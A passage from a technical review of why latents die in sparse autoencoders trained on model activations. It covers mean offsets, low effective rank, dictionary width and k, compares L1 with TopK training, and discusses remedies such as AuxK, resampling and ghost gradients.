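This share includes the always-negative latents. The rest have positive pre-activations on some inputs but are always outranked.

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. Under the formulas, at $\gamma = 1$, about 1 latent in 100,000 is always negative ($\Phi(-4.26)$) and about 3 per cent are never in the top $k$ ($\Phi(-1.84)$). At $\gamma = 8$, these shares rise to 30 per cent ($\Phi(-0.53)$) and 97 per cent ($\Phi(1.89)$). The table adds values of $\gamma$ between and beyond these two.

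| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never in the top $k$ (includes always negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (too low, see below) |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit as $\gamma$ grows | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3, because it calculates the bar from the shifts alone. At $\gamma = 1$, the signals spread the pre-activations as widely as the shifts do, so the actual bar is higher than the formula gives. Multiplying $t_k$ by $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$ roughly corrects for this. It raises the estimate at $\gamma = 1$ from 3 to about 20 per cent but hardly changes the one at $\gamma = 8$.

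The always-negative share levels off at one half because, when $\gamma$ is very large, only the sign of the shift matters, and a random direction is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. The share that never reaches the top $k$ can rise much higher, to $1 - k/n$, because in the extreme case the same $k$ latents fire on every input and the others never do.

One mechanism leaves roughly half the latents dead, regardless of width. It sets an upper limit on one kind of death in an untrained SAE, and a TopK SAE on the same activations would start with nearly all its latents dead.

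These shares depend little on the size of the sample used to count dead latents. Extending the sample from 100,000 to 10 million inputs raises $C$ from 4.26 to 5.20. At $\gamma = 8$, this lowers the always-negative share from 30 to 26 per cent and the share never in the top $k$ from 97 to 96 per cent. Unlike latents that respond to rare features, most of these latents would stay silent however many inputs we sampled.

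### How well γ predicts the initial dead share

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations with a single offset coordinate, which let them set $\gamma$ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and followed the predicted curves. It followed the same curves when they varied the spread instead of the mean, which supports the idea that the share depends on the ratio of the two.

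They then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial dead share, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$. They fitted no parameters to these data. Subtracting the mean activation removed most of the initial deaths in nearly every model, which is strong evidence that the offset causes them.

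A rank correlation shows that $\gamma$ puts layers in roughly the right order, but it doesn't test whether the predicted shares are correct. Most layers lay close to the predicted curve for always-negative latents, but some layers of two protein models, ESM3 and ESM2-650M, had 5 to 15 per cent fewer than predicted. The derivation assumes that signals follow a normal distribution, but extreme signals are more common in these layers. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, nearly twice the expected 4.3. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead under the formula but fires occasionally in practice. Simon and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper bound for such layers.

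The five language models in the test are all far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama-3.1-8B, and they supply only 87 of the 454 combinations. For every language model on which they trained SAEs, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no latents dead. Those SAEs had 8,192 latents, so the mean could still have an effect in much wider ones. The result does suggest that the offset is a more serious problem in protein and vision models than in language models of this size.

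### Recovery during training

An SAE can in principle leave this state by learning a $b_{\text{pre}}$ equal to $\mu$, which removes every shift, so that each latent responds only to the content of the input. To see how long this takes, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data for up to 2 million steps of 4,096 examples each, 20 times as many steps as in their standard runs on real models.

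At $\gamma = 20$, the outranked latents started firing again within about 200,000 steps. Latents that point towards the mean fire on every input at first, and training uses them to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder columns have length one, so this requires very large activations. Once they reproduce the mean, their activations fall and so does the activation needed to enter the top $k$, which allows other latents to fire. Freezing the bias left this recovery almost unchanged.

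Always-negative latents depend on movement of the bias to recover. With a frozen bias, their pre-activations did not change and none of them recovered. With normal training, their number declined slowly but had not reached zero after 2 million steps. By then, the bias had covered about 90 per cent of the distance to the mean at $\gamma = 20$, but only 50 to 70 per cent at $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75 to 90 per cent of all latents were still dead. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias had covered 99 per cent of that distance within about 200,000 steps.

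The bias learns slowly partly because its gradient does not grow with the size of the mean. The gradient of an encoder weight does, because it includes the input as a factor. Live latents can therefore learn to reproduce a large mean with small changes to their weights, while the bias has to change by the full size of the mean.

The live latents also remove the error that would otherwise push the bias towards the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the bias, at $\gamma = 20$, the bias moved 99 per cent of the way to the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the weights were trained too, it moved only 87 per cent of the way in 1 million steps.

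In real models, the bias can have a long way to move. The mean activation vector of AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000 over 384 coordinates, so even if it were spread evenly, each coordinate of the bias would have to move by about 4,000. Under a steady gradient, an optimiser such as Adam moves a number by roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 100,000 steps would cover about 10, or 0.25 per cent of the way. This is in line with Simon and colleagues' observation that, after 100,000 steps, the bias had captured less than 0.3 per cent of the mean in AlphaFold3 and in layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ESM3.

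Recovery thus depends on the absolute size of the mean, which $\gamma$ doesn't capture, so we can use $\gamma$ to estimate how many latents start out dead but not how many will be dead after training. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98 per cent of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98 per cent of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83 per cent on ESM3.

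Recovery of outranked latents can also create new always-negative ones. When the activations of live latents fall, some drop below zero, and those latents become silent. On the artificial data at $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset about half of the recovery. At $\gamma = 30$, the outranked share fell by 32 percentage points and the always-negative share rose by 31. Many latents had switched from one group to the other, but the total dead share hardly changed. AuxK prevents many of the new always-negative deaths at moderate $\gamma$ but does not make the bias learn faster.

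The limit of one half on the share of always-negative latents applies only at initialisation. In the Stable Diffusion SAE, their share rose by 76 percentage points as the outranked latents recovered, so it must have ended well above half.

With a smaller $k$, a latent needs a larger activation to enter the top $k$. This may be why the SAEs in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* recovered dead latents more slowly at small $k$, and why some of the sparsest always had some dead latents. The SAEs were also trained with an auxiliary loss, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

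### Deaths that the mean does not explain

Simon and colleagues mainly analysed TopK SAEs on the residual stream. An L1 SAE has no top-$k$ cutoff, so only the always-negative formula applies, and the offset can silence at most half of its latents at the start of training. They also found deaths from the offset in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, but did not analyse the deaths that the sparsity penalty causes during training. Several of these SAEs on high-$\gamma$ models missed the intended L0 of about 64, which makes their shares of dead latents hard to compare with the TopK results.

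Even in TopK SAEs, latents can start dead without any offset. In the genome model Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by the variance along them) account for 99 per cent of the variance. Only latents aligned with these few directions have pre-activations that vary enough to reach the top $k$. Subtracting the mean lowered the initial dead share from 96 to 73 per cent, and about 58 per cent were still dead after training.

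Simon and colleagues measure this concentration by effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variance. They expect serious trouble after mean subtraction only when the effective rank is below about 2 per cent of the number of coordinates. Wang and colleagues studied attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B with effective ranks of 1,000 to 2,400, about a quarter or more of the 4,096 coordinates, yet up to 94 per cent of the latents trained on them died. The 2 per cent threshold comes from untrained dictionaries of 8,192 latents, so a high effective rank may not protect a wider dictionary or prevent deaths later in training.

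## Why does the dead share grow as the dictionary widens?

A TopK autoencoder fires $k$ latents per token however wide its dictionary is, so with $n$ latents, the average latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. With 131,072 latents and $k = 64$, that is once in about 2,000 tokens, or nearly 4,900 times in a 10-million-token test. Widening the dictionary therefore makes the average latent fire less often without necessarily leaving any dead. A latent is dead only if others outrank it on every token, so explaining the rising dead share requires showing why the firings go to a smaller fraction of the dictionary as it widens.

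### Competition for a fixed number of places

In the formula for latents that never reach the top $k$ in an untrained SAE, $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, width enters only through $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$, the height of the bar. The live count is

$$A = n\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)\right].$$

When $\gamma = 8$ and $k = 64$, widening the dictionary from 8,192 to 131,072 latents raises the bar from 2.42 to 3.30 standard deviations of the shifts. The dictionary becomes 16 times wider, but the number of live latents grows only 1.5 times, from about 240 to about 370, so the dead share rises from 97 to 99.7 per cent. The growth exponent $\alpha$ is 0.15, lower than in any of the trained series.

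The growth is slow because the latents with the largest shifts occupy the places on almost every input. Others can displace them only if their shifts lie within $C/\gamma$, here 0.53 standard deviations, below the bar. As the dictionary widens, the bar moves further into the tail of the bell curve, where this band contains a smaller share of the latents. For very wide dictionaries,

$$A \approx k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{C\,t_k}{\gamma} - \frac{C^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

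which is within 20 per cent of the full formula at the two widths above. Since $t_k$ grows only as the square root of the logarithm of $n/k$, the live count grows more slowly than any power of the width. It is nearly proportional to $k$, however.

If there is no offset (the mean activation is zero) and the activations vary in many directions, all latents have similar chances of entering the top $k$. The largest of 100,000 signals is about 4.26 standard deviations, well above a threshold of 3.30, so nearly every latent gets in at some point. With even a modest offset of $\gamma = 1$, and with the correction for low $\gamma$, the dead share rises from about 20 per cent at 8,192 latents to about 65 per cent at 131,072.

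Simon and colleagues checked the effect of $\gamma$ using untrained dictionaries on artificial activations with 100 coordinates. They varied the width from 1,000 to 10,000 latents and $k$ from 5 to 100, and the dead share rose with $\gamma$ in every combination. The figures for 131,072 latents are extrapolations far beyond that range.

This explanation does not apply to L1 dictionaries, which have no top-$k$ threshold. The formula for always-negative latents, $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, contains neither $n$ nor $k$, so an offset would leave the same share of latents dead at every width. The rise from 2 to 65 per cent in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries must therefore have another cause.

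### Activations that vary in few directions

Latents can also have unequal chances when the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. They subtract the mean from the activations and compute the singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, which are proportional to the standard deviations along successive perpendicular directions. With $p_j = s_j / \sum_i s_i$, the effective rank is

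$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

It equals the number of coordinates if the activations vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary along a single line.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank is about 60 per cent of the number of coordinates for the attention output, but about 90 per cent for the MLP output and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text when they kept only the strongest directions. To recover 99 per cent of the performance lost by zeroing the activations, they needed 39 per cent of the directions for the attention output, 95 per cent for the MLP output and 97 per cent for the residual stream. They attribute the difference largely to the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads, which shrinks some directions much more than others.

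The ordering isn't universal, although Wang and colleagues say it is. Their appendix lists a lower effective rank for Qwen3-4B's residual stream (990) than for its attention output (1,122).

The dead shares broadly follow the effective rank. Wang and colleagues compared the attention output with the residual stream of the same layer in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at three widths and three values of $k$. More latents died on the attention output in all 27 comparisons.

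Widening a dictionary doesn't change the rank of the activations, so low rank alone explains a high dead share but not a rising one. A simple calculation shows how width and low rank can interact. Suppose the activations have zero mean and vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others. Only the part of an encoder row that lies in those $m$ directions affects the pre-activation. On each input, the top $k$ latents are the ones whose rows have the largest components along that input. A latent whose row has only a short component in the $m$ directions is never in the top $k$.

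For random rows, the squared length of this component, in suitable units, follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. A latent can reach the top $k$ only if the length exceeds $t_k$, so

$$A \approx n\,P(\chi^2_m > t_k^2).$$

The table gives the results for $k = 64$, assuming that the sample contains inputs in every possible direction. A real sample would miss some directions, especially at larger $m$, and leave more latents dead.

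| Directions in which activations vary | Live of 8,192 | Dead | Live of 131,072 | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 440 | 95% | 570 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 1,730 | 79% | 3,680 | 97% |
| 10 | 6,780 | 17% | 48,200 | 63% |

The genome model Evo1 has 99 per cent of its variance in 4 of 4,096 components, which is close to the four-direction case in the table. Its initial dead share after mean subtraction was 73 per cent, compared with 79 per cent in the table. The agreement is partly luck, because Evo1's four components do not carry equal variance.

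A further experiment supports a causal link between uneven variances and dead latents. As Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variances of Evo1's components, the dead share fell steadily from 73 per cent, reaching zero before the variances were fully equal. Rescaling each coordinate separately, which leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, lowered the dead share only to 49 per cent.

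Even there, unequal variance explains only part of why latents die. The typical live latent had a pre-activation variance 2.9 times that of the typical dead one, but some latents with moderate variance were also dead. Simon and colleagues explain that such a latent may follow the same pattern as a stronger one, so that both peak on the same inputs and the weaker one never ranks higher.

The deaths on Llama's attention outputs are harder to explain this way. The outputs have effective ranks in the thousands, and if the variance were equal across that many directions, the calculation would predict practically no deaths at these widths. But the variance is not equal, and Wang and colleagues understate how unequal it is because they compute effective rank from singular values. For example, singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.2. Simon and colleagues apply the same formula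 to the variances, which here are 100, 1, 1 and 1 and give 1.2. Simon and colleagues' 2 per cent threshold therefore can't be applied to Wang and colleagues' figures.

Effective rank also fails to predict some large differences in the dead share. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, 3,611 and 3,634, but at 65,536 latents and $k = 32$, 61 per cent of latents died on layer 15 and 1.4 per cent on layer 23. Simon and colleagues also tested untrained dictionaries after subtracting the mean. They found that 21 per cent of latents were dead on the first layer of the protein model ESM3, compared with 2 per cent on the first layer of the vision model DINOv2-L, which has a slightly lower effective rank relative to its size.

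Wang and colleagues call low rank a key factor but leave the mechanism open, naming competition between latents and optimisation dynamics as possible explanations. Their best evidence that low rank plays a causal role comes from changing how the latents are initialised. Restricting the initial directions to the strongest directions of the attention output greatly reduced the number of deaths, while restricting them to a random subspace of the same size made training worse. The choice of initial directions therefore matters, but this does not explain why the dead share rises with width.

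### Less training for each latent

Wider dictionaries also tend to receive less data per latent. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until the loss had nearly stopped improving and found that the number of tokens required grew as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. Tokens per latent therefore fall as $n^{-0.4}$ or $n^{-0.35}$, so a dictionary eight times as wide gets only 44 to 48 per cent as many tokens per latent.

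Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, since the number of tokens from which each latent learns would otherwise approach zero. But the exponents measure how quickly reconstruction converges in dictionaries trained with methods that kept most latents alive, so they do not show that a shortage of tokens kills latents.

Templeton and colleagues' scaling-law fits showed that the best width increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps as the computing budget grew. The number of steps per latent therefore fell, though they caution that this trend may change at larger budgets. They defined "best" as the lowest loss, which a dictionary can reach with many dead latents if the live ones reconstruct the activations well enough.

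Fewer than 300 latents fired per token, so the average latent fired at most 286 times per million tokens in the narrowest L1 dictionary and at most 9 times in the widest. The widest dictionary would have needed about 32 times as many tokens to give each latent the same number of updates.

Training also has to suppress latents more strongly in a wide L1 dictionary. If the encoder starts with random directions, zero biases and centred data, about half the latents fire on each input. Reaching 300 active latents per input means cutting the average firing rate from 50 per cent to 0.03 per cent in the narrowest dictionary and 0.0009 per cent in the widest. A latent that fires this rarely is closer to never firing, so a smaller overshoot would kill it. This is a plausible reason for the rise in the Sonnet dictionaries, but no experiment with them isolates it. Another possible reason is that the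 most common concepts already have latents, which leaves rarer ones for the additional latents to learn.

For TopK dictionaries, the average number of updates per latent can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained every dictionary in their width series on 800 million tokens. With $k = 32$ and 65,536 latents, that is about 390,000 firings per latent, which should be plenty. But on the attention output of layer 7, 94 per cent of the latents were dead by the end of training. If the survivors had received all the firings, they would have averaged 6.5 million each. Most latents received far too few updates, both because the firings were unevenly distributed and because the data was limited.

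The smaller learning rates that wider dictionaries require may also raise the dead share. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width, so making a dictionary 16 times as wide cuts the maximum learning rate to a quarter. If the activations have an offset, the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ then needs about four times as many steps to reach the mean, which delays the recovery of always-negative latents. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand avoids this delay.

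### How a small k makes widening less effective

The effect of width depends strongly on $k$. The table shows the exponent $\alpha$ for Wang and colleagues' dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from their dead shares at 16,384 and 65,536 latents. An exponent of 1 means the live count grows in proportion to the width.

| Activations | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
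| Layer 7 attention output | 2,351 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Layer 15 attention output | 2,506 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Layer 23 attention output | 2,654 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Where the exponent is clearly below 1, it increases with $k$. On the layer 7 attention output, quadrupling the width raised the live count by 57 per cent at $k = 32$, but by 181 per cent at $k = 128$. The exponents of 1.00 arise because almost no latents died in those dictionaries at any width.

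Competition at initialisation predicts an interaction like this because the dead share in the formula depends on $k$ and $n$ only through the ratio $k/n$. Doubling the width $n$ should therefore have the same effect on the dead share as halving $k$. The average number of firings per latent on a fixed number of tokens also depends only on this ratio.

The trained dictionaries do not follow this rule. On the layer 15 attention output, three of them have the same ratio of 1 to 512:

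- With 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, 69 per cent were dead.
- With 32,768 latents and $k = 64$, 55 per cent were dead.
- With 65,536 latents and $k = 128$, 37 per cent were dead.

For all six kinds of activation, halving $k$ from 64 raised the dead share more than doubling the width from 32,768 latents did. So $k$ must affect the dead share in some way beyond its ratio to the width. A few latents may fire on nearly every token, leaving fewer of the $k$ places open to the rest. If they took 15 places, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 would nearly triple the number of open places, from 17 to 49. Counting these latents would test this explanation.

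*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* reports slow recovery at small $k$, which fits this pattern, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite trend.

### Which of these deaths longer training would undo

Of the possible explanations, too little training most clearly predicts that dead latents will recover with more tokens. It applies best to latents that still fire occasionally, since a latent that never fires gets no gradient of its own. If too little training fully explained the rise in Wang and colleagues' series, training the 65,536-latent dictionary on 3.2 billion tokens instead of 800 million should bring its dead share down to about that of the 16,384-latent dictionary.

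Deaths from competition under an offset are partly reversible, since outranked latents recover much faster than always-negative ones. But Simon and colleagues' standard dictionary for artificial data had only 100 latents, with $k = 5$, so their recovery experiments do not show how long latents in a wide dictionary would take to recover.

When activations are low-rank, how far dead latents recover during training depends on how strongly the activations are concentrated in a few directions. On Evo1, training reduced the dead share by only about a fifth. In the early layers of four other models, 21 to 26 per cent of latents were dead at initialisation after mean subtraction, and Simon and colleagues report that these shares fall to near zero more easily during training. More training doesn't remove the cause, because the activations keep the same few dominant directions. Dead latents can recover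 only if training turns the live ones towards more specific patterns, leaving some inputs on which the dead ones can activate.

A small $k$ slowed recovery in the weather-model dictionaries but did not prevent it. Those runs used an auxiliary loss, so they can't show whether longer training alone would have been enough.

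## Do L1 and TopK training leave different numbers of dead latents?

Two results from 2024 seem to show that TopK training leaves far fewer dead latents than L1 training. In Templeton and colleagues' L1 dictionary of 34 million latents, 65 per cent were dead, compared with 7 per cent in Gao and colleagues' TopK dictionary of 16 million. The TopK dictionary also had more live latents, about 15 million against 12 million, though it was less than half as wide.

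The two dictionaries differ in many ways besides the training rule. The L1 dictionary was trained on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the TopK dictionary on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The L1 dictionary is also twice as wide, and dead shares tend to rise with width. To reduce dead latents, Gao and colleagues used AuxK and started every encoder row parallel to its decoder column. Without any remedies, up to 90 per cent of the latents died in their tests on GPT-2 small. TopK training alone can therefore leave a larger dead share than the Sonnet dictionary had.

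The two teams also had different aims when choosing how long to train. Templeton and colleagues sought the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the computing power to continue until the loss stopped improving. In smaller runs, they found that the best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for reaching the lowest loss with a given amount of computation. They also noticed, but did not test systematically, that lowering the learning rate in runs with the latter aim reduced the number of dead latents. The teams' different training aims could therefore explain part of the gap between the two dictionaries.

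Another difference, the initialization of $b_{\text{pre}}$, probably matters less. Gao and colleagues initialize it to the geometric median of the activations, which a few extreme inputs hardly affect. This removes most of the offset that can leave latents dead from the start. Simon and colleagues note that later Anthropic releases omit this step. But an offset can't explain why the share of dead latents rose with width in the Sonnet series.

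### L1 and TopK dictionaries from one team

Gao and colleagues also trained L1 dictionaries as baselines for their TopK ones. By the 10-million-token test, the baselines generally had few dead latents, no more than the TopK dictionaries. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths, and resampled dead latents (gave them new weights) four times during training. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with a warm-up that raises the L1 penalty gradually over 5 per cent of training. They are less confident about the GPT-4 baselines than the GPT-2 small ones.

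This is a much closer comparison than the one between Sonnet and GPT-4. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on the same activations, with parallel encoder and decoder directions and the same starting value for $b_{\text{pre}}$. But each used its own remedy for dead latents, so this compares L1 plus resampling or warm-up with TopK plus AuxK. The result shows that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty can avoid a high dead share, but not which rule would leave more latents dead without a remedy.

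The fixed-width comparisons between L1 and TopK used 32,768 and 131,072 latents, so they also provide little evidence about very wide dictionaries. A low count of dead latents in the L1 baselines is unsurprising, since even the Sonnet dictionary with eight times as many latents as the larger of these had only 2 per cent dead.

TopK still reconstructed the activations better at the same L0, and its advantage grew with width. Since the L1 baselines had no more dead latents than TopK, dead latents can't be the main reason for that advantage. A more likely reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks every activation that stays nonzero.

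### Fewer dead latents can mean more duplicates

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained seven kinds of dictionary on two language models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M) and two vision models (CLIP and DINOv2). The activations have 768 coordinates in all four models, and the dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents, with an L0 of about 32, 64 or 128. The TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries used AuxK. Choi and colleagues list no revival method for the L1 dictionaries, which they call ReLU SAEs.

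They count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one input in a million. For the language models, they use 20 million tokens, so a latent could fire 19 times and still count as dead. They also look for duplicates, groups of live latents whose decoder columns point in similar directions. They group the latents at four levels of cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.9 and average the four counts. A latent is usable if it is neither dead nor a duplicate.

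Averaged over all models and settings, 94 per cent of latents were usable in the L1 dictionaries, 99 per cent in the TopK dictionaries and nearly 100 per cent in the BatchTopK ones. At these widths, L1 training without a listed remedy therefore left at most about 6 per cent of latents dead on average. The actual share was probably much lower, because duplicates also count as unusable and Choi and colleagues found that L1 dictionaries were particularly prone to them. For example, the narrowest and sparsest CLIP dictionaries had no dead latents with either L1 or TopK, but the L1 dictionary had 36 duplicates and the TopK dictionary had 1.

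Choi and colleagues also report that TopK methods left many latents dead in some settings. Plain TopK's lowest average share of usable latents was 98 per cent, on DINOv2, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across nine settings. Therefore, none of those settings can have lost more than about 15 per cent of its latents.

The selection of runs somewhat favours L1. Training an L1 dictionary to the intended L0 takes trial and error with the penalty. Among the L1 runs within 15 per cent of the target, Choi and colleagues chose the one with the highest product of usable share and consistency across random seeds. An L1 run with many dead latents was therefore less likely to appear in the results.

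The loss function may explain why L1 dictionaries have more duplicates. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction and split an activation of 10 into 6 and 4. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same as if one latent carried all 10, because both depend only on the sum. The L1 loss therefore does not directly favor removing the second latent. Under TopK, the pair takes up two of the $k$ places when one would be enough, so training can lower the loss by giving the second place to a different latent. A redundant latent might therefore survive as a duplicate under L1 but die under TopK, and a count of dead latents would include it only in the second case.

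Some of these duplicates may be distinct, however. At the loosest level, two directions up to 53 degrees apart count as duplicates, so the count could include separate but related concepts.

### When rare features are much rarer than common ones

Choi and colleagues also used artificial data, for which they knew the true feature directions. They gave each dictionary as many latents as there were features, and each observation contained about 60 features on average. No latents died under L1 or TopK at any width, either when all features were equally common or when some were moderately more common than others.

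L1 and TopK training left different numbers of dead latents when a feature's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the 100th most common feature appeared a tenth as often as the 10th. The table gives the average number of dead latents over three seeds. $R^2$ is one minus the normalised MSE, so a negative value means a worse reconstruction than always predicting the mean.

| Width | L1: dead | L1: $R^2$ | TopK: dead | TopK: $R^2$ | BatchTopK: dead |
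|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 275 (9.0%) | −0.07 | 22 (0.7%) | 0.52 | 5 (0.2%) |
| 6,144 | 135 (2.2%) | −0.38 | 200 (3.3%) | 0.35 | 62 (1.0%) |
| 9,216 | 68 (0.7%) | −0.30 | 573 (6.2%) | 0.11 | 1 (0.01%) |
| 12,288 | 198 (1.6%) | −0.29 | 1,723 (14.0%) | 0.27 | 1,002 (8.2%) |

Under TopK, the dead share rose steadily with width, despite AuxK. A lack of examples can't explain this, because at the frequencies Choi and colleagues chose, even the rarest of the 12,288 features appeared in about one in 2,000 of their million observations, or nearly 500 times.

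The L1 dictionaries show no such trend, and at the largest width they had far fewer dead latents. But their reconstructions were worse than a constant guess, and at 12,288 latents their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 to the true ones, compared with 0.36 for TopK. Most of the L1 latents were alive but didn't represent any of the features in the data, so comparing only the number of dead latents would make L1 look like the better rule when it produced the worse dictionary.

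### The strength of the L1 penalty

L1 training can also leave most of a dictionary dead at the same width. The evidence comes from Choi and colleagues' method, which has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the latent activations that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. An optional second step keeps the same latents active but recalculates their activations without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage it causes.

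They tested this second step on Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 110. Without it, they needed a penalty of 3.0 to reach that sparsity, and 9,767 latents (79 per cent) were dead. With it, a penalty of 1.5 was enough and no latents died, although about 3,200 were duplicates. On CLIP, no latents died with or without the step, at penalties of 0.8 and 1.2.

The second step and the weaker penalty were introduced together, so we can't tell which kept the latents alive. Still, the result fits the earlier account of how an L1 penalty makes latents go dead. It also shows why L1 training has no typical share of dead latents. The penalty needed to reach a given L0 depends on the activations and on the rest of the method.

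### When the activations have a large offset

Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries on models whose mean activation is large compared with its variation. Besides TopK dictionaries, they trained L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries of 8,192 latents, aiming for an L0 of about 64. With JumpReLU, 62.8 per cent of latents were dead on the vision model DINOv2-L and 67.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both shares fell to zero when they subtracted the mean activation.

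Subtracting the mean also brought the JumpReLU dead share to zero on AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, but these dictionaries had more than 640 latents active per input, ten times the target. When so many latents fire on each input, each latent is much more likely to fire at least once. A TopK dictionary can't avoid dead latents this way because its L0 is fixed. A low dead share under L1 or JumpReLU therefore means little unless L0 is also close to the target.

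In L1 dictionaries, Simon and colleagues could partly separate deaths caused by the offset from deaths caused by the sparsity penalty, because different methods prevented them. Subtracting the mean prevented the deaths at low penalties. Ghost gradients, an auxiliary training signal for inactive latents, prevented some of the deaths at high penalties but did not reduce those caused by the offset.

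Sparsity pressure can kill latents under TopK too. Simon and colleagues report that lowering $k$ during training can have the same effect as a strong L1 penalty. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues also lowered $k$ during training but rarely had trouble with dead latents, so the outcome must depend on other settings as well.

These experiments also don't show whether L1 or TopK training leaves more dead latents, because Simon and colleagues report TopK results after 1 million training steps but L1 and JumpReLU results after 100,000.

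### How many latents each rule can silence

Nothing guarantees that any latent survives L1 training, and a strong enough penalty would silence the whole dictionary.

TopK training can't do that, because whenever one latent drops out of the top $k$, another takes its place. But the same few latents can still take most of the places.

When activations have an offset, the comparison also depends on when the latents are counted. An early count would make TopK look worse than a later one, because a TopK dictionary starts with many more dead latents than an L1 dictionary, but most of the extra ones are only outranked by other latents and can recover fairly soon.

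### A fair test in a wide dictionary

A direct test at the width of the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries would change only the training rule. The L1 and TopK autoencoders would use the same layer of the same model, the same tokens and the same initial weights, at widths of perhaps 1, 4 and 16 million latents. At each width, the researchers would adjust the L1 penalty until L0 matched $k$, and choose both learning rates by the same criterion. They would count dead latents on one held-out sample and also report duplicate latents and reconstruction error.

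A comparison of L1 and TopK would need some runs without remedies for dead latents, because the same remedy would not affect both equally. Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK sends no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. All dead latents in an L1 dictionary have negative pre-activations, but many in a TopK dictionary have positive ones, which AuxK can use.

A smaller experiment could separate two of the explanations. Wang and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents on the attention output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 94 per cent of the latents were dead at $k = 32$. The comparison would be an L1 dictionary of the same width, trained on the same activations with its penalty set for an L0 of 32. If nearly as many of its latents died, the cause would more likely be the activations or the low L0. If far fewer died and the reconstruction was about as good,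 the cause would more likely be the competition for places under TopK.

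## Which training changes keep latents alive, and how well do they work?

Most recent TopK recipes use AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. AuxK has brought the share of dead latents close to zero in many dictionaries, but it works much less well when the activations have a large offset. Removing the offset before training solves that problem. When activations vary mainly in a few directions, it may also be necessary to change the data or the latents' starting directions.

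### Resampling, ghost gradients and L1 warm-up

A dead latent gets no gradient, and the earliest remedy was to replace its weights. Bricken and colleagues (2023) periodically reinitialised dead latents towards directions with a high reconstruction error, a method called resampling. Its drawback is that a latent that dies just after one round stays dead until the next. In their L1 baselines, Gao and colleagues tried resampling every 12,500 and every 25,000 steps, which is 1.6 or 3.3 billion tokens at their batch size.

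Jermyn and Templeton (2024), in *Ghost Grads*, replaced these occasional resets with a continuous training signal. They computed a reconstruction from the dead latents and sent gradients back through it. The signal scales with the exponential of the pre-activation, so it is never exactly zero. But if an offset holds a latent's pre-activation at −10, the exponential factor is $e^{-10}$, about 1/22,000 of its value at zero. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did not stop the offset from killing latents in their L1 dictionaries.

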